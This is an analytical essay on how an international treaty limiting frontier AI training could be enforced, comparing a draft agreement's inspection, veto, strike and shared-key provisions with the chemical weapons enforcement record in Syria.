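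This matters mainly for hidden sites, because members accept continuous monitoring at the data centres they declare. The draft lets anyone keep a cluster of up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring, but at the same working speed, such a cluster would need about five years to reach the training limit. A government that wanted to train a powerful model in secret would therefore need a much larger undeclared cluster. A challenge inspection is the most direct way to find out whether a suspicious building contains one.

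It would be better to copy the CWC's red light and let an inspection go ahead unless both council members vote to stop it. Adding members to the council would not help while it decides by consensus, because each new member could block inspections too. The draft already guards against harassment by allowing at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, letting that country reject individual inspectors, and forbidding inspectors to pass on secrets unrelated to the agreement. Given these safeguards, the consensus rule mostly protects a member that has something to hide.

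Even so, the two governments might reject a red-light rule. The United States accepted one when it joined the CWC, but a law it passed in 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A better voting rule also wouldn't guarantee that anyone requested an inspection, as the CWC's record shows.

### The case for two vetoes

Scher and colleagues argue that an AI agreement can't work without both the United States and China, and that powerful states will join only if doing so serves their security. Neither country is likely to let a group of smaller countries, or its main rival, order it to hand over its chips. A treaty that gives both a veto might restrain them for as long as they want it to work, which is more than a stricter treaty would do if both refused to sign it.

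The draft also relies less on the council than the council's list of powers suggests. Under Article X, each of the two countries runs its own verification effort with its own intelligence services. Members may not interfere with one another's satellites and other lawful surveillance, or deliberately hide sites from them. The technical body must give both countries everything it learns, unfiltered. Members must offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. China could therefore learn that an American company had broken the limit without an American vote, and would need that vote only to make the finding official.

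The United States and Russia had a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes the joint commissions that oversaw the START treaties, which limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. The commissions decided by consensus, and under the first treaty the two sides settled disputes there or through diplomacy. In August 2022, Russia halted inspections under the latest treaty, New START, and six months later suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but each had lost an important way to check that the other was doing so.

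Consensus between two rivals can therefore work for years and then end over an unrelated dispute. The nuclear treaties could survive some uncertainty because each side could already destroy the other, so a few extra missiles would hardly have mattered. An AI agreement would have less room for error if a single secret project could produce a superintelligence.

The two vetoes do less harm when the violator is a third country. If the United States and China both wanted to stop it, they could inspect its sites, cut off its chip supply and impose sanctions together. An ally of one of them would be harder to stop. The United States, for example, could protect a friendly government in the council, as Russia protected Assad's in the UN Security Council.

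### Protective Actions

Article XII of the draft allows a member to act without the council. If there is "credible evidence" that any state or group is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to, a member may take necessary and proportionate measures to stop it. These can include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks on data centres. Except in emergencies, the member must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

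The article also sets limits on such attacks. The attacking state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack to change a government or take territory. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews each attack afterwards.

Two details weaken these limits. First, Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A run costing little more than a million dollars could therefore meet the first condition for an attack, although bombing a data centre over it would hardly be proportionate. Second, the council's review would apparently need consensus, like its other decisions, so the United States could veto a finding that it had bombed a site without good reason.

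The legal basis is also doubtful. Article XII relies on the UN Charter's right of self-defence and says that the speed of the threat may require a state to strike first. But the traditional test for striking first, which Koplow traces to a nineteenth-century dispute over a ship called the *Caroline*, requires a threat so immediate that it leaves "no moment for deliberation". The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, and critics argued that there was still plenty of time for diplomacy. A government that wanted to strike a half-built data centre would have the same difficulty showing that the threat was immediate.

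### The missile strikes on Syria

Russia could veto Security Council resolutions, but the United States and its allies attacked Syria twice over chemical weapons without the Council's approval.

| Date | Attackers | Targets | Main justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2017 | United States, with 59 cruise missiles | Shayrat airbase | A vital national interest in preventing the spread and use of chemical weapons |
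| 14 April 2018 | United States, Britain and France, with 105 missiles | A research centre at Barzah, near Damascus, and two storage sites near Homs | Britain: relief of extreme humanitarian suffering. France: Syria's breaches of the CWC and Council resolutions. United States: national interest in deterring chemical attacks |

Only Britain published a detailed argument under international law. It claimed a right to use force to relieve extreme suffering when there is no practical alternative and the force is limited to that purpose. Most states do not accept such a right. Koplow sets out the orthodox view that force is lawful only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and Syria had attacked none of the three countries. Many governments still sympathised with the strikes. When Russia asked the Council to condemn those of 2018, only three of the fifteen members voted in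 favour.

The first strike did not end the chemical attacks. Syrian aircraft were using Shayrat again within days, and the air force dropped chlorine on Saraqib ten months later and on Douma two months after that. The second strike may have done more, since OPCW investigators have attributed no later attack to the Syrian government. But the government recaptured Douma at about the same time and soon controlled all the suburbs of Damascus, so it had less use for chemical weapons. The United States also accused it of using chlorine again in May 2019. The missiles did not destroy the whole arsenal either, since inspectors found bombs from it in 2026.

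The 2017 strike also shows the risk of letting each state judge the evidence for itself. The United States attacked Shayrat three days after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, but the JIM could not later establish with certainty that the aircraft used in the sarin attack had come from Shayrat. Under Article XII, the attacking state would also decide whether its own evidence was credible, and independent investigators would reach their conclusions later, if at all.

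The strikes were possible because Syria could not hit back at the United States. The United States warned Russia before the first one, to avoid killing Russian soldiers at the base. Scher and colleagues offer other precedents for Article XII, including the bombing of Iraq in 1998, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. If China bombed an American data centre, or the United States a Chinese one, the promise not to retaliate would probably do little to prevent retaliation.

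### A treaty with its own enforcer

Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, considered a different way around the Security Council for two future treaties, one to abolish nuclear weapons and another to stop mass atrocities. Each treaty would create a body that could authorise force against a violator by a large majority. The Council's five permanent members would all belong to this body, but none would have a veto. The Council would keep the main responsibility for peace, and the new body would act when a veto blocked the Council.

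The idea of denying violators a veto dates back to 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the UN. The plan failed as the Cold War began.

Koplow identifies two legal obstacles. Article 103 of the UN Charter makes the Charter prevail over any other treaty, including a later one. The Charter's ban on force in Article 2(4) is also widely regarded as a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that any treaty conflicting with it is void. On this view, a treaty permitting invasion would be void, just as a treaty permitting slavery would be.

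Koplow answers that consent changes the nature of the act. A state may give away territory, admit foreign troops or merge with another state, though nobody may force it to. If a state agrees in a treaty that others may use force to correct a future violation, he argues, that force is not really "against" it. The operation would also leave the state's borders unchanged and carry out a choice it had made freely. If there is no conflict with the ban on force, Article 103 does not apply.

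The government under attack would no longer agree, so Koplow's argument requires the original consent to be irrevocable. Arms control treaties, however, usually let members leave. Under the MIRI draft, too, a member might withdraw, so the council may limit chip production to keep such a state from building superintelligence quickly. Some lawyers reject Koplow's whole argument, which he himself calls "a close case". Louis Henkin, for example, said that a treaty permitting an invasion like the American one of Panama in 1989 would be void.

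Past treaties offer mixed precedents. In 1960 Cyprus gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to act if its constitutional settlement broke down. Turkey invoked that right when it invaded in 1974, and its troops have never left. The African Union adopted a more careful rule in 2002, which allows it to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. A state under discussion can present its case but must then leave, so it can't vote on its own punishment.

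Koplow's argument could partly support the MIRI draft, because members that accept Article XII agree in advance to let others attack their data centres, which is a form of the consent he describes. But the article also covers countries outside the agreement, which have not consented. It also lets a single member decide to attack, whereas Koplow would require the votes of many.

His more practical suggestion is to have the Security Council endorse the new body when states create it. At that point the five permanent members would presumably all support the treaty, and none would yet be defending a violator. Resolution 2118 instead promised measures against Syria but left them to a later vote. An early endorsement would strengthen the legal case, though lawyers might still dispute whether the Council can hand over its powers.

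None of this would make it safe to attack a nuclear power. Koplow accepts that the United States, Russia and China would remain largely immune in practice. He allows one possible exception, for a violation that posed an imminent threat to another superpower. Scher and colleagues see superintelligence as such a threat. The part of Koplow's plan that does not involve force is probably the most useful for an AI treaty. States can lawfully agree that a majority may order an inspection or stop chip sales, and neither of the two obstacles he describes prevents this.

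### Shared keys

A technical design could let each power stop the other's AI work without a vote or an attack. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any member can halt another's work by withholding its key. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the council can use the off switch only by consensus.

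One way to build this would be to make each chip stop after a set amount of work unless both governments issued it new licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes licensing of this general kind among the tools for a "Compute Pause Button", along with the remote shutdown of large clusters. It acknowledges that some of the tools that require hardware changes are not ready for use.

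The size of each licence would determine how much computing a violator could do before anyone could stop it. If a licence lasted a week, the data centre with 100,000 chips could perform about 24 times as many operations as the MIRI draft's training limit allows. If each licence instead covered 10¹⁹ operations per chip, the data centre would have to stop just as it reached the limit, after about seven hours at full speed. But it would then need new licences several times a day even for lawful work, such as answering users' questions. The two governments would have to automate the renewals and keep a way to interrupt them.

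Each government would also worry about misuse. China might withhold its key during a dispute over Taiwan or trade, shutting down American hospitals and banks that relied on AI. The United States could do the same to China, and the threat of retaliation might deter both, but neither would want to depend on the other's restraint in a war. Negotiators could reduce the danger by applying the scheme only to data centres suitable for very large training runs.

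Remote controls also have technical weaknesses. Scher and colleagues warn that chip owners could probably bypass today's controls or refuse to install the necessary software, so inspectors would still have to be on site. The keys would not affect undeclared chips. China makes some of its own chips, and the United States might suspect it of leaving the lock out of a secret batch. China would have similar suspicions about chips designed in California.

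If the technology worked, shared keys would be the strongest of these measures against the United States or China, because either country could stop a declared data centre in the other within hours. For the same reason, they may be the hardest for either government to accept.

### Reputation

Finke assumes that states will not have such keys. He therefore expects great powers to face only minor material pressure to comply, and their main reason for complying to be the damage a violation would do to their reputations. He thinks reputation would matter most if countries with advanced AI still had much to gain from trading with countries that lacked it, but he is unsure whether they would.

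The United States and China have reputations to protect. Both want other countries to buy their AI services and host their data centres, and a government caught in a secret training run would find it harder to persuade anyone that its systems were safe. But reputation deters a hidden violation only if other states are likely to find it and believe the evidence.

Past cases are discouraging. Russia has lost four elections at the OPCW, with no sign that this changed its conduct in Ukraine. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although UN inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Wasil and colleagues recount that the other parties kept supporting the agreement but could not make the United States return. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting power over its rivals would have even less reason to care what they thought.

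### Fear of war

Katzke and Futerman (2024) think in *The Manhattan Trap* that an agreement might need little formal enforcement. Countries want to race because they assume that the first to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres and chip factories before it was finished. Once leaders understood this, the prospect of war "may be enforcement enough".

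They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The table gives one country's payoffs, using the numbers in their example. Their own table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the best choice in every case and contradict their explanation.

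| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This country races | 2 | 1 |

If the other country holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. On these numbers, verification could be far from perfect and still give a country enough confidence in its rival to hold back.

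The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which is set at 2. If a government thought winning the race was worth 9, it would need 50 per cent confidence before it held back. If it thought winning was worth more than 10, it would race whatever its rival did, and the two countries would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Fear of war therefore restrains only leaders who believe that even the winner would probably suffer.

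Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which leaders might not be frightened enough to hold back. Suppose the US government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the US does not. A government concerned only with its own survival would build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman respond that the government should also weigh the risk of war and the threat to American democracy. Their argument is reasonable, but it would work only if the president believed it.

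The threat of attack also has to be credible. To destroy an American data centre, China would have to risk nuclear war without being certain that the project inside was about to succeed, so a violator might reasonably expect its rival to hesitate. Sabotage by hacking is a more credible threat because it is easier to deny and less likely to start a war, but it might only delay the work.

Katzke and Futerman also doubt that any realistic promise or penalty could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. If they are right, the sanctions in Article XI would not stop the United States or China once either decided it needed superintelligence to survive. Verification would still be valuable because it could reassure both governments before they reached that point.

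### An agreement that may not last

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, draws more modest lessons from the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency. He finds that such bodies are good at establishing facts, but that enforcement depends on the great powers. He writes that the OPCW can remove a member, but the CWC forbids this, which strengthens his point about enforcement. He expects periods of good compliance to alternate with periods of tension, and concludes that an AI agreement should aim to buy time for safety research, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years.

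If the United States or China wanted to end its restraint, it might leave openly instead of cheating. Finke would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, because he reasons that a state with too little freedom under an agreement is more likely to violate it. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken about that long. Members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to compete with them.

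The same four-month notice period would be less useful if the United States withdrew. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so China could restart its own projects in that time but probably not catch up. A longer notice period would protect China better but give the United States more reason to leave without notice.

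## How long the measures took and how much they covered

Four months' notice would protect the other members of an AI agreement only if they could respond within four months. In the Syrian case, only penalties that governments imposed on their own authority came that quickly. The table counts each delay from the attack that prompted the measure. The IIIM had no single trigger, so its delay is counted from the Ghouta attack. The EU's delay is counted from the Salisbury poisoning, the clearest trigger for its first listings.

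| Measure | Triggering attack | Date of measure | Delay | Who was reached | What it cost them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US missile strike | Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017 | 7 April 2017 | 3 days | Shayrat airbase | Damage, with flights resuming within days |
| US sanctions | Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017 | 24 April 2017 | 20 days | 271 SSRC employees | Any US assets, dealings with Americans |
| JIM finding | Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017 | 26 October 2017 | 7 months | Syrian government | Reputation only |
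| EU sanctions | Salisbury, 4 March 2018 | 21 January 2019 | 11 months | Four Russian officers | Travel to the EU, any assets there |
| Evidence repository | Ghouta, 21 August 2013 | 21 December 2016 | 40 months | Nobody directly | Nothing until a court uses the evidence |
| Suspension | Ltamenah, 24 March 2017 | 21 April 2021 | 49 months | Syrian state | Its vote and the right to hold office |
| French arrest warrants | Ghouta, 21 August 2013 | 13 November 2023 | 123 months | Four men | Safe travel |
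| First suspect in French custody | Ghouta, 21 August 2013 | 2 December 2026 | 159 months | Bassam al-Hassan | His liberty |

Measures took longer the more governments had to agree and the more proof they needed. The US Treasury could rely on its own assessment, while the French judges needed evidence against particular men. The Treasury's figure of 20 days understates the delay, because the SSRC was already making Syria's chemical weapons at the time of the Ghouta attack. Counted from that attack, the same listing took 44 months.

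### From Ltamenah to the suspension

| Step | Date | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First of the three attacks | 24 March 2017 | |
| OPCW members vote to name perpetrators | 27 June 2018 | 15 |
| IIT starts work | June 2019 | 12 |
| IIT publishes its findings | 8 April 2020 | 10 |
| OPCW Executive Council sets the 90-day deadline | 9 July 2020 | 3 |
| Director-General reports that Syria missed it | 14 October 2020 | 3 |
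| Conference suspends Syria's rights | 21 April 2021 | 6 |
| Total | | 49 |

The OPCW had no attribution team at work for the first 27 months. A treaty with a standing team would avoid that wait, but the other 22 months would still be a long time. The investigation by the OPCW's team, the IIT, took ten months, and members needed another year to act on the finished report. They could not skip that stage because, as the OPCW notes in its report on Kafr Zeita, the IIT has no authority to make a final finding that a state has broken the treaty.

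The coalition may also have lost some support by waiting. Mexico and Cameroon voted for the 90-day deadline but abstained on the suspension nine months later, according to *OPCW Member States Hold Syria Accountable for Chemical Weapons Use* (2021) by FDD, a Washington think tank. FDD called the suspension "appropriate, albeit overdue".

The IIT's other reports came out 38 to 112 months after the attacks they covered. Most of the longest delay, for Kafr Zeita, came before the IIT took up the case. The fact-finding mission reported on that attack in January 2022, more than five years after it happened. The IIT started work two years later and finished in about 22 months. More investigators could probably have shortened the wait, though they would have had the same difficulty getting into Syria.

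### How many attacks the measures covered

The Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin, compiled the most detailed public list of chemical attacks in Syria. Schneider and Lütkefend (2019), in *Nowhere to Hide*, examined 498 reported attacks for GPPi and confirmed 336. By May 2020 they had confirmed 349 out of 519, as they reported in *The Syrian Regime's Approach to Chemical Warfare*. Honeyman, Heslop and MacIntyre, in *The Fall of the Syrian Regime*, break the 349 down into 334 attacks by the government, eight by the Islamic State group and seven by unknown attackers.

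| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported attacks examined by GPPi | 519 |
| Attacks confirmed by GPPi | 349 |
| Attacks attributed by the JIM or the IIT | 13, ten of them to the government |
| SSRC employees on the US list of April 2017 | 271 |
| People named in the French warrants | 5 |
| Suspects in custody in France | 1 |
| People known to have been convicted | 0 |

The JIM and the IIT therefore attributed to the government about 3 per cent of the attacks that GPPi blames on it. According to SNHR's *From Documentation to Accountability* (2026), a UN commission of inquiry held the government responsible for at least 32 attacks. That is still only about a tenth of GPPi's count.

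Counting attacks understates the coverage, because a few attacks caused most of the deaths. Honeyman and colleagues find that sarin accounted for less than 5 per cent of incidents but more than 80 per cent of at least 1,900 recorded deaths. Khan Shaykhun and Douma, which the JIM and the IIT attributed, account for around 8 per cent of the deaths. Including the French judges' findings on Ghouta, which no court has yet tested at trial, raises the share to roughly two-thirds, using SNHR's figure of 1,144 people killed there.

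Coverage of the perpetrators is harder to measure. SNHR's *Between Pain and Agony* (2024) counts at least 387 officials, officers and workers involved in the attacks. The US Treasury chose the 271 people on its list by their employer, so the two lists may hardly overlap. Besides the suspect in France, there are at least two men whom Syria has detained over chemical attacks. One is Adnan Aboud Hilweh, a brigadier general whom SNHR considers among the officers most responsible for Ghouta. In May 2026 SNHR knew of no public confirmation that he was under judicial investigation.

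### Why the counts differ

SNHR, one of GPPi's sources, counts 222 attacks, far fewer than GPPi does. Both attribute nearly all the attacks they count to the government, SNHR 98 per cent and GPPi about 96 per cent.

Much of the difference comes from the standard of proof. GPPi includes an attack if one highly reliable source or two independent secondary sources support it. Of the 334 government attacks, 110 meet only this minimum standard and 155 meet the highest. The OPCW's investigators confirm far fewer attacks because they examine each case themselves and have looked at only a small part of the total.

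Researchers also have to decide what counts as one attack. Lütkefend and Schneider (2020), in *Methodology*, suggest treating munitions that land within a kilometre and two hours of each other as a single incident. Counting by village or by night would give a different total. This may be why two accounts of the OPCW fact-finding mission's work disagree. SNHR reports 43 confirmed attacks out of 58, and the online course on arms control gives 20 out of 74.

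Some areas were also easier to investigate. GPPi has the most confidence in its data from Aleppo and the north-west, where people could carry evidence across the Turkish border. Human Rights Watch (2018) combined seven sources and, where they disagreed about injuries, used its own confirmed figure or the lowest estimate. None of these counts is definitive, but even the lowest, 20 in the online course, is higher than the 13 attacks that the JIM and the IIT attributed.

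### Attacks before and after each measure

The table compares attacks in the six months before and after each of six events, using GPPi's 2019 list, which dates every confirmed attack. The figures include a few attacks by the Islamic State group and exclude any on the day of the event.

| Event | Six months before | Six months after | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 2118, September 2013 | 30 | 6 | US threat of air strikes, Syria joining the CWC |
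| Creation of the JIM, August 2015 | 85 | 13 | End of heavy fighting over Idlib |
| Creation of the IIIM, December 2016 | 45 | 22 | End of the battle for Aleppo |
| US sanctions, April 2017 | 48 | 14 | US missile strike 17 days earlier |
| French-led Partnership, January 2018 | 9 | 16 | Offensive against Eastern Ghouta |
| Allied missile strikes, April 2018 | 24 | 0 | Surrender of Douma |

The timing of attacks may make almost all the measures look more effective than they were. The government used chemical weapons most when it was fighting hardest for territory, so a measure adopted at the end of an offensive would look effective even if it had done nothing. In 2015, attacks fell from 30 in May to 12 in June and seven in July, before the JIM existed. They rose again in late 2016, during the battle for Aleppo, while the JIM was naming perpetrators.

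The pause in 2013 is more convincing. GPPi's list has no attacks between 28 August and 23 December, although the war continued. The United States was threatening air strikes for part of that time, and Syria was giving up its declared stocks. The attacks then resumed, mostly with chlorine. The listed attacks averaged about four a month before Resolution 2118 and between five and six a month from then until April 2018.

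The later measures cannot have caused the decline, because they came after it. The last attack in GPPi's updated list took place on 19 May 2019 at Kbanah, in north-western Syria. The IIT published its first report eleven months after that attack, and the suspension came almost two years after it. In March 2020 Russia and Turkey agreed a ceasefire in Idlib, which greatly reduced the fighting. The threat of further penalties might still have discouraged new attacks, but the ceasefire would have kept the number of attacks about as low without that threat.

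Even the date of the last chemical attack is disputed. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohammad Katoub, says the latest documented attack was on 5 December 2024 in the village of Khattab (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*), three days before Assad fell. If Katoub is right, neither the suspension nor the French warrants stopped the government from using chemical weapons when it was desperate.

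### Restraint or a change of government

The evidence of restraint is strongest for sarin. Syria gave up about 1,100 tonnes of chemical agents after 2013, and no later attack killed nearly as many people as Ghouta. Schneider and Lütkefend also credit the missile strikes of 2017 and 2018 with restoring deterrence, because they knew of no sarin attack after the 2017 strike and no chlorine attack after the 2018 strike. An attack at Kbanah later ended the pause in chlorine attacks. These gains came mainly from disarmament and the threat of force, so they are weak evidence that sanctions or suspension worked.

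A second argument is that the measures protected the ban elsewhere. Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob (2021), in *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context*, judged the norm against chemical weapons "bruised but intact". Assad's government always denied the attacks, which suggests it still thought admitting them would harm it. But nobody can know how many governments would have used chemical weapons if Syria had gone unpunished. Becker-Jakob (2019), in *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria*, was less positive about Syria itself, finding that the international response had neither ruled out further attacks nor held the perpetrators to account.

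Syria clearly cooperated more with the OPCW after the change of government. Assad's government completed none of the OPCW's three demands in the four years between the missed deadline and its fall. Two months after Assad fled, an IIT member entered Syria for the first time, as part of the Director-General's delegation (OPCW, 2026). By November 2025, OPCW teams had made seven deployments and collected more than 6,000 documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Jeles (2026) reported for the state news agency that Syria had handed over around 100,000 documents by October 2026.

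The measures may still have influenced the new government. Katoub wanted Syria's rights back without waiting for the next annual Conference, so the suspension gave the OPCW something to offer. Investigators also had old files and a list of unanswered questions ready when Syria gave them access. The measures seem to have been much more useful in helping the new government, which was willing to cooperate, than in changing Assad's behaviour.

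### AI timescales

An AI agreement might not have time to wait for a new government. Besides the four-month build and the seven-month US lead over China, Finke cites twelve months for the fastest data centre planned at gigawatt scale. Measured against those figures:

- The OPCW's 90-day deadline would use about three-quarters of the fastest build.
- The year that OPCW members took to act on the Ltamenah report would be enough to build the gigawatt data centre.
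- The full 49 months would cover twelve of the fastest builds, one after another, or seven times the US lead.

Construction could become faster, and new chip controls or better Chinese chips could change the lead. A violator could also start a forbidden run without building anything, by using a large data centre it already had, and could pass the MIRI draft's limit within hours.

AI inspectors would have one advantage, because a large data centre takes months to build and is hard to hide from satellites. They could ask questions before it opened. If a treaty gave them 30 days to investigate, the accused 14 days to correct the problem and members seven days to vote, the process would take 51 days, leaving more than two months of a four-month build. This schedule would require a standing team with access already agreed, and members willing to vote on less evidence than the IIT gathered.

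### Violations that can be undone

A delay matters less if the violator can still correct the violation. Syria should have declared its remaining chemical bombs in 2013, but destroying 42 of them in 2026 was still worthwhile because nobody could use them afterwards. No late measure could undo the deaths at Khan Shaykhun.

| AI violation | Can the violator undo it? | Most useful response |
|---|---|---|
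| Undeclared chips | Yes, by declaring or surrendering them | A short deadline, then a pause in chip deliveries |
| Refused inspection | Mostly, though evidence may disappear | An immediate pause in deliveries |
| Forbidden training run in progress | Yes, by stopping it and deleting the saved versions | A halt within hours or days |
| Finished model kept by its developer | Only if every copy can be found | Sealing the model and inspecting the site |
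| Model released to the public | No | Prevention, then warnings and defences |

Penalties that last until a state complies work well for undeclared chips but make little sense for a released model, because anyone may have copied the weights and the violator cannot recall them. If members impose such a penalty anyway, the state has no way to end it and less reason to cooperate on anything else. A fixed-length penalty would be better, and would serve mainly to discourage future releases.

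Enforcement therefore has to begin before a dangerous model is finished. A treaty could penalise earlier violations that inspectors can detect, such as failing to account for chips, refusing inspectors entry or exceeding the licence for a training run. But this would also penalise some states that would never have built anything dangerous.

### Penalties agreed in advance

Settling the penalty before anyone breaks the rules is the surest way to save time. For example, under the 2015 Security Council resolution that lifted nuclear sanctions on Iran, the sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the nuclear agreement complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could use its veto to let the sanctions return, but not to prevent it. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back in September.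 The procedure got around the veto but did not secure everyone's compliance, because Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions.

An AI treaty could use automatic penalties where the facts are simple and a mistake would do limited harm:

- An accusation could immediately oblige the accused to keep all its records.
- A refused inspection could pause chip deliveries for 30 days.
- A missed deadline could suspend the state's vote.

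Cutting off rented computing would also be quick, but it could disrupt hospitals and companies that had done nothing wrong, so members should probably approve it first. Military action and criminal punishment should never be automatic.

False alarms could be common even if inspectors were very accurate. Suppose they check 100 data centres every month, and one check in a hundred produces a false alarm. That makes about 12 a year. If there is one real breach a year and inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching it, only about 7 per cent of alarms are genuine. An automatic shutdown after each alarm would mostly punish innocent operators.

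A second, independent check of the same accuracy would cut false alarms to about one every eight years, and about 87 per cent of the alarms that passed both checks would be genuine. But inspectors would then miss nearly one real breach in five, and the second check would take time. If both checks relied on the same faulty chip register, they would not be independent, because the second would repeat the first's mistake.

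A sensible compromise would be to require one alarm for an inspection and an order to preserve records, and two for a halt to any computing. The halt could end after two weeks unless members voted to extend it. If the finding proved wrong, the treaty could provide compensation for the operator's losses, but the lost time could not be recovered. On Finke's estimate, a mistaken one-month halt of all advanced training in the United States would reduce the country's lead over China by about a seventh.
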